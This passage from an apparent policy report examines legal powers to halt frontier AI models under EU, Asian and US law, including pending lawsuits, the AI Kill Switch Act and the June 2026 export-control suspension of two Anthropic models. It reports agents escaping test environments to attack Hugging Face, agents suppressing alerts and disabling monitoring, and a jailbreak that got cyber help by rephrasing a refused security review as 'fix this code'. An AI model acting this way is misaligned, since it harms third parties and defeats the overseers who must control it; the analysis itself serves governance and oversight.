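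Two other provisions come closer to providing a way to shut a system down. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar for the person overseeing them, and Article 26 requires a business to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez points out that no public authority may use the stop button.

Much of this does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules, including the stop button and the duty to suspend. They now start in December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 79 to 83 have formally applied since August 2026, but Articles 82 and 83 have almost no use until the high-risk rules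 start. Article 79 can still be used against systems that break a rule already in force. One such rule, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

National enforcement may also be patchy. The Commission has acknowledged that it will depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

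The Digital Omnibus strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. These should include ChatGPT and Claude. The Office can withdraw or recall such a system, inspect the developer's premises in the EU and appoint outside auditors. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for every day that a developer ignores an order. Because the total keeps growing, a developer may be less willing to accept this penalty than a single fine under Article 101.

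An auditor can also complain to the AI Office about a system, and the office can act on that complaint, whereas for models the AI Act gives a formal right to complain only to companies that build on them. But the AI Office has to find that the system broke a rule, and a dangerous answer from a chatbot may not be a breach while the high-risk rules are on hold. For the water-plant jailbreak, the rules on models therefore still look more promising.

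### The developer's own promise

A developer can also commit to a halt by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that it meets its obligations. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that has not found a model's systemic risks acceptable will keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary.

The signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. If an auditor reports the water-plant jailbreak and the signatory considers the remaining risk tolerable, Measure 4.2 requires no action. The auditor's report would still make that judgement harder to defend, and the Commission must take a signatory's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. So the commitment is more useful as evidence in a later dispute than as a way to stop a model quickly.

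### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, some requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

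On September 11 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been reporting incidents, but her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that information requests were the usual first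 step and that a formal investigation could follow. Three months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still finding out what had happened, and a recall did not seem close.

### Vietnam, South Korea and China

The Asian laws in Perez's survey are shorter, and some would allow a quicker stop.

| Law | Who may order a stop | On what trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The competent state agencies | A serious incident; for systems older than the law, also a risk of serious harm | The system |
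| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The running system and the service |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of the Act, found by an investigation | The violation, which may mean the service |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | The relevant regulators | A provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | The service |
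| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | The relevant regulators | A provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | The service |

Perez thinks Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping AI more completely than any other national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also demand a suspension or recall. But before an incident, the authorities can stop only systems that were already running when the law took effect, and only during a transition period of 12 to 18 months. If an auditor warned that a new, more capable model was unsafe, the authorities could not stop it until a serious incident had occurred.

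Under South Korea's older law, an agency head who sees imminent danger can request an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. The agency doesn't have to show that the company broke a rule. But any central agency can make the request, none has the lead, and the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency. South Korea's newer law has a clearer chain of command, but the minister can act only after an investigation.

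China's 2023 rules mainly cover illegal content. A provider that discovers such content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service. The 2026 rules, which cover services that imitate human interaction, address safety more directly. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep the records. An auditor's finding could create a duty to act in China, but only if it concerned this kind of service and the provider accepted that the threat was major.

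### Acting before anyone has proved harm

Most of these powers depend on an incident or a broken rule. The main argument for intervening earlier is that some damage is irreversible. Switching off an agent does not recall the messages it has sent or the payments it has made, and switching off a model does not clean a town's contaminated water. An authority that has to wait for proof of harm may be unable to act until after a disaster.

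Commercial pressure strengthens this argument, because a law that leaves the decision to the developer relies on the party with the most to lose from a halt. Virkkunen warned that competition could lead companies to release products they had not tested enough, and said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

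Aviation offers an imperfect precedent. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every 737 MAX on preliminary evidence about the aircraft's flight-control software. The case supports acting before investigators have proved the cause, but it is weaker support for acting before anyone has been hurt.

Opponents can reply that early evidence about AI is often wrong. For example, METR's inflated first estimate for GPT-5.4 would have led a regulator with a ten-hour threshold to halt the model because of a flaw in the test. A halt can also do harm. Perez gives the example of an escalator, where anyone may press the red button but an unnecessary stop can injure riders. A halt on Mythos would deprive people defending computer networks of a valuable tool.

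A power based on suspicion is also hard to challenge. When the US government used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models in June, it cited a way around their safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. A government could use the same vagueness to punish a company it disliked or to favour a competitor. Authorities that get most of their facts from developers are also poorly placed to judge quickly, as the Commission's reliance on press reports shows.

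These objections are much stronger against a long halt than a short one. If a regulator wrongly blocks a new model for ten days, the developer loses some sales and its customers keep using the old model, whereas wrongly leaving the water-plant jailbreak open for that long could kill people. That justifies letting an authority stop a release on thin evidence for a short, fixed time, after which it must produce better evidence or lift the order. The EU's interim measures come close to this, but the procedural regulation puts no time limit on them. Withdrawing a service that hospitals or network defenders already depend on should require stronger evidence, because the halt itself could put people at risk.

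## United States courts and proposed federal powers

No AI statute in the United States gives a federal agency the power to stop a running model. Officials can use a law written for another purpose, as they did with export controls in June 2026, or ask a judge for an order. Politicians and companies have drafted laws that would grant that power directly, but Congress has not passed any of them.

### Executive Order 14,409

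Before May 2026, some administration officials compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order President Trump signed on June 2 is much weaker. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

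If government testers found the water-plant jailbreak in that time, they could warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay the release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. A model dangerous only because of its biology skills would fall outside the scheme, since the benchmark measures cyber capabilities.

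Section 3(c) withholds authorisation for a licensing system but does not forbid the FDA approach, although Tech Policy Press reads it as doing so. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The export-control order of the same month therefore didn't contradict Section 3(c).

The administration favors a voluntary scheme because it argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies and delay good cyber tools for the people who defend hospitals, banks and utilities. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the White House reportedly edited the order in response to industry concerns. A voluntary scheme can work well while the developer and the government agree about a risk, but an adverse finding matters most when they disagree.

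### What a judge would ask after an adverse audit

A lawsuit can take years, so a plaintiff who wanted a model stopped soon would ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the judge decides the case. Federal courts decide whether to grant one using the test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision. Environmental groups had sued over naval sonar exercises off southern California, saying the exercises injured whales and dolphins. A lower court had ordered the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions. The Supreme Court lifted both restrictions.

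Under *Winter*, plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. The Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court's standard, a "possibility" of irreparable harm, was too lenient.

A plaintiff relying on an adverse audit would probably have the most trouble with the first part. The audit may prove that a model is dangerous, but the plaintiff must also show that the developer has probably broken a law. In the water-plant case, a plaintiff could argue that the developer had created a public nuisance, or that it had misled customers by advertising safeguards that fail in four attempts out of five. The second claim would be easier to prove because the audit contradicts the advertising.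 However, a judge could remedy it by ordering the developer to change the advertising, without stopping the model.

Deaths from poisoned water are irreparable harm, but the plaintiff would have to show that they are likely. The auditor's 60 attempts show what happens when somebody uses the jailbreak, but they are little evidence of whether anybody will. The developer's lawyers would point out that two specialists needed nine days to find it. If someone posted the jailbreak online, the plaintiff's case would immediately become much stronger. An auditor who expects a finding to reach court should therefore estimate how many attackers could find the jailbreak and reach the controllers, and how soon. The harm must also threaten the plaintiff, so a water utility could sue more easily than an auditor.

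The other two parts depend largely on how much the plaintiff asks for. An order to block requests about industrial controllers until a retest would do the developer little harm. Withdrawing the model would cut off every customer, including those who use it to defend computer networks. In *Winter* the justices gave great weight to testimony from senior naval officers that the restrictions would damage training, and a developer that supplies the military could call similar witnesses.

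In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period if there is good cause. But a private plaintiff normally has to provide security for the defendant's losses in case the order proves wrong, and few plaintiffs could cover the losses from withdrawing a leading model. The auditor would most likely appear as a witness. A confidentiality agreement would not excuse the auditor from a subpoena, though the developer could ask the judge to seal the evidence.

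The main cases of 2026 are all in state courts, which have their own versions of the test that can be easier for a government plaintiff to meet. In California, if a government body sues under a statute that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the judge weighs the actual harms to both sides.

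### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Uthmeier filed a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction.

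WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six requests by the state's attorney general. One would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. Two others would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and restrict the collection of young children's data. The remaining three would forbid OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, pretending it has human attributes, or letting it prolong conversations to hold users' attention. The state argues that it doesn't need to prove irreparable harm, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026).

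Uthmeier used Altman's public support for slowing down AI to argue for an injunction against OpenAI. The motion calls this a rare request for an injunction that the defendants have themselves endorsed, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. But Altman had backed a slowdown across the industry, and OpenAI replied to Florida that it wanted policies for every AI company, "not just one company". A halt that applied only to OpenAI could send its customers to competitors whose models might be no safer.

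The request to stop development also goes well beyond much of the original complaint. If ChatGPT harms children, an order to keep children off it is an obvious remedy. But to stop OpenAI from training new models, the judge would have to accept that the training itself probably breaks Florida law and threatens people there. The judge could easily grant the protections for children and refuse the rest.

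The motion was still pending in mid-November, about seven weeks after Florida asked for urgent help, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that autumn and has since resumed. The motion cannot have caused the announcement of the pause, which came three days earlier.

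If Florida won, OpenAI would need an outsider's approval before developing a new model, which no auditor can currently require. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. That ban could last a very long time, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model is aligned.

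### California and the nonprofits

California's suit of November 16 alleges that OpenAI tests its models unsafely, and that this breaks the state's Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI stop the allegedly unlawful practices and remove the nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

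The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 loss-of-control incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court instead counted each misled user as a violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders probably matter more than the penalties.

California's evidence suits an injunction better than Florida's does, because the harm it wants to prevent has already happened at least once. The complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's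 own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. One of the alleged incidents involved access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

OpenAI can argue that it has tightened its controls since July, so those incidents are a poor guide to what its models will do next. But Attorney General Rob Bonta points to OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

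On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under the same Unfair Competition Law. They want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's current best, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. The ban would last long enough for safety measures to catch up, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

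Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- building AI that is as capable as people in general, or far more so (superintelligence)
- putting advanced AI into use despite a risk of catastrophe
- putting AI into use that breaks into other people's computers
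- putting AI into use that its developer may be unable to contain

The hacking claim has the strongest legal basis, because unauthorised access to computers is already a crime. No statute clearly forbids a company from developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits also rely on nuisance law and California's policy of promoting safe AI development.

The plaintiffs' best evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a November securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that has described a risk to investors will find it hard to argue in court that the risk is imaginable only in fiction. But Amodei's estimate is about the future of AI in general,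 and a judge applying a test like *Winter*'s would want to know what the next model is likely to do before the trial.

The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general doesn't have to do. They say they diverted resources from other work to respond to the threat. This may be enough, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The defendants could still object that a freeze on more capable systems is a poor remedy for the danger. It would leave the water-plant jailbreak working in today's models, and someone would have to decide what "more capable" means for systems that improve at some tasks and not at others. As of November 13, no ruling had been reported and no defendant had filed a response.

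The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can also ask a federal judge for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking that law or is about to. As with the state suits, it would need evidence of deception or an unfair practice, and an audit could provide some. On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises.

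### How a court cancelled the 2010 drilling moratorium

Courts can also end a halt. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a major oil spill. In late May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for rigs, sued along with other businesses, and on June 22 Judge Martin Feldman granted them a preliminary injunction against the moratorium.

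In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Feldman did not question that the government could suspend unsafe drilling, but he found that it had failed to explain why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. The Interior Department's safety report never mentioned the moratorium's 500-foot threshold and seemed to treat 1,000 feet as the start of deep water. It also gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, which several of them publicly denied. A court may set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the evidence does not support it, so Feldman thought the plaintiffs would probably win. On the other parts of the test for a preliminary injunction, he cited the lost business and jobs and the risk that rigs would move to other parts of the world.

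The government appealed, but the appeals court declined to restore the moratorium during the appeal. On July 12 Salazar replaced it with a new suspension that would run until November 30. The new suspension was based on the type of drilling equipment instead of the water depth, and came with a much fuller explanation. He lifted it early, on October 12. Feldman later held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed this in 2012 because the injunction had not forbidden a new order. The June ruling did little to help the industry, since the department did not approve the first deepwater well of the kind it had suspended until the end of February 2011.

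Government economists estimated in September 2010 that the six-month halt would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs around the Gulf and cut drilling operators' spending by $1.8 billion. BP, which had been drilling the well that blew out, agreed to put $100 million into a fund for rig workers who lost their jobs. Other businesses, such as Hornbeck, lost work even though they had no part in the accident.

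An agency that halted every large AI model because one had failed would invite the same challenge. A good audit could help it avoid Salazar's mistake by identifying which models share the faulty safeguard or training method and explaining why the halt should cover only those. The agency would also have to report accurately what the auditors had recommended. A developer's court victory may be brief, since Salazar wrote a better order just three weeks after losing.

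### SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

California nearly enacted a law, SB 1047, that would have made the court route much easier. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to build in a way to fully shut down a model, including its training, and commission yearly outside audits. The bill would also have forbidden them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. The attorney general could have used an adverse audit in court as evidence that a developer had broken this rule, a legal link that the water-plant finding lacks today.

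Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His best objection was that it regulated models by size and cost, so the public might feel safe while a smaller, specialised model did equal damage. He also said the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting.

The main federal bill with a published shutdown power is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The sponsor's text of July 13 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) would require these companies to keep the technical ability to cut off individual users, stop a model from answering anyone, and shut it down.

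The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
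- the system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of them counts if it happens during red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) or other structured testing, so an audit finding would not be enough for an order. Homeland Security could not act on the water-plant jailbreak until someone had used it to do great harm, and even then the developer might argue that the attack was not the AI system's own conduct.

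The testing exception could even exclude the attack lawmakers cited in support of the bill. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, though only after escaping its controlled environment. The sponsor's text predates OpenAI's disclosure of the attack by eight days, which may explain why the exception doesn't clearly address such a case. A better exception would stop applying once a system reaches anything outside the test.

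The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. After a hearing, a company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

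The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's decision and no end date for the order, and it does not specify what the company must show to restart. A Secretary could keep a model offline for months on weak evidence unless the judges intervened. But a Secretary who needed a judge's permission first might lose hours while agents copied themselves to other computers.

In August, Rep. Ted Lieu argued that Congress should pass the bill by the end of the year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown would disrupt businesses that depend on a model. The bill partly addresses this. When Homeland Security writes its rules, it must consider requiring milder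 measures, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version, and account for the risk to critical infrastructure.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Under this draft, The Next Web reported, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The differences from SB 1047 and the Kill Switch Act are large:

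| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach of the law, including release despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A covered incident outside testing | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A court, if the government asks |
| What must be shown | The breach, and grounds for an injunction | No stated standard of proof | That the risk is both imminent and catastrophic |
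| When a judge is involved | Before the halt | After the halt, if the company appeals | Before the halt |

Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The water-plant jailbreak shows why they might worry. The government could probably convince a judge that mass poisoning would be catastrophic, but would struggle to show that it was imminent while nobody outside the audit knew about the jailbreak. By the time attackers were clearly about to use it, a court hearing might come too late. The draft also would not require evaluators to hold a licence, so the government might have to rely on evidence from an unvetted firm.

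The best defence of Anthropic's draft is that a judge protects developers from arbitrary or political orders. The suspension in June came with little explanation, which gave Anthropic good reason to want a hearing first. A law could still allow a short emergency stop, of 14 days for example, and require the agency to persuade a judge before extending it. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the draft has such a rule.

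In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further than the draft. It proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. The government could use that power before a model was available to anyone, whereas the Kill Switch Act mainly covers systems that companies already offer to customers. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait would apply even without an adverse finding, to give auditors time to look for one.

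David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. The charge has some force. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working in its offices, so a law requiring them would cost it less than a competitor that had none. A company that helps to write the rules can also choose thresholds that suit it. But a power to block training, or a compulsory wait after a big advance, would first restrict whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders.

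The suspicion of self-interest fits Anthropic's October draft better, though the draft would benefit every large developer, including Anthropic's competitors, by setting a high burden of proof for the government and leaving evaluators unlicensed. Some critics call the draft weak, while others call the November plan a trap for smaller rivals. These are opposite objections, and a legislator would have to check each clause to see who gains from it.

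Federal law could also take away powers that states now have. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, though the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft from June would also temporarily override certain state AI laws. The suits in Florida and California rest largely on general consumer protection and nuisance law, so their future could depend on whether Congress overrides only laws written for AI or also general laws that states apply to it. If Congress overrode both and set a high standard for a federal halt, stopping a dangerous model could become harder than it is now.

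Unless the current Congress passes the Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who have stressed the need to regulate AI, won control of the next Congress in November. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

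## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026 the US government halted two Anthropic frontier models without any of these proposed laws. The Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad, to the models three days after their release. It withdrew the controls 18 days later, after a repair and a retest.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its classifiers blocked cybersecurity requests that looked dangerous, along with many that were probably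 harmless. If the classifiers failed badly enough, anyone could get the hacking skills that Anthropic had decided to withhold from the public.

### The deadline and the order

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 that week and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about another subject, and officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). According to a Financial Times report, carried by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, Jassy spoke to officials on Friday, June 12, mostly about frontier models in general. In both accounts, the finding reached the government partly by word of mouth.

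The two sides also disagree about what happened that Friday. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Politico reported, according to Digital Today, that the administration first sought a voluntary takedown and waited about an hour and a quarter for Amodei to take its call.

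Anthropic argued on the phone that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same, and it left Fable 5 and Mythos 5 online. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ordering the suspension arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m., more than four and a half hours later. On Axios' timeline, the 90 minutes were an ultimatum that expired almost three hours before the order arrived, though some accounts describe them as the time Anthropic had to obey the order.

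### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's order required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the order also covered a Canadian living in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic cut off everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

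Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Americans to lose access to the model too and knew the order would have that effect. Even so, export control is an odd way to stop a dangerous product, because a developer that verified its users' nationality could have obeyed the order and kept serving every American, including criminals. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the order also risked locking out some of the researchers needed for the repair.

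It is also unclear why a jailbreak of Fable 5 would lead to the suspension of Mythos 5, whose partners did not need a jailbreak. The government may have had another reason. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

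### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to an expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the department had never used this power before.
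- A regulation allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get hold of an item.

The regulation is a poor fit because it concerns a list of countries, while Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national. A more basic problem is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model. They send it a question and get text back. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely, with no transfer of the underlying technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the law did not yet cover it.

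Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the legal framework plausible. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help develop.

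Anthropic did not test these arguments in court. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once and Future Fable 3*, guessed that the company would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but that suing might end any chance of a political settlement. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The department withdrew the order a week later.

### What the Amazon report showed

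The most detailed outside account of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. According to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic gave her a copy, and she says Anthropic does not pay her.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the patches work. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work and thinks no developer could block it without making the model worse at repairing software. More than 80 cybersecurity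 executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, though at least some had not read the report.

There are also reasonable arguments that the jailbreak was dangerous. An attacker could ask Fable 5 to fix someone else's program, compare the two versions to find the flaw, and exploit it in the original. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues more carefully that, because Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, an easy way around them could be a national security risk.

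Anthropic found that eight other models could write the same exploit. Several weaker models could also find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order cannot restrict. This is strong evidence that the demonstration itself was harmless. It is weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because testing it on easy targets doesn't show whether it would also unlock harder tasks.

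Mowshowitz proposed an experiment to settle the matter. Testers would take real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos, but not Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, had been able to find and exploit. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it using Fable 5 and the Amazon technique, while others tried with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the government would have no case. Anthropic's published account describes no such test, although the company says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities.

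### Earlier tests and missing evidence

Fable 5 had been tested before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch days before the department suspended it.

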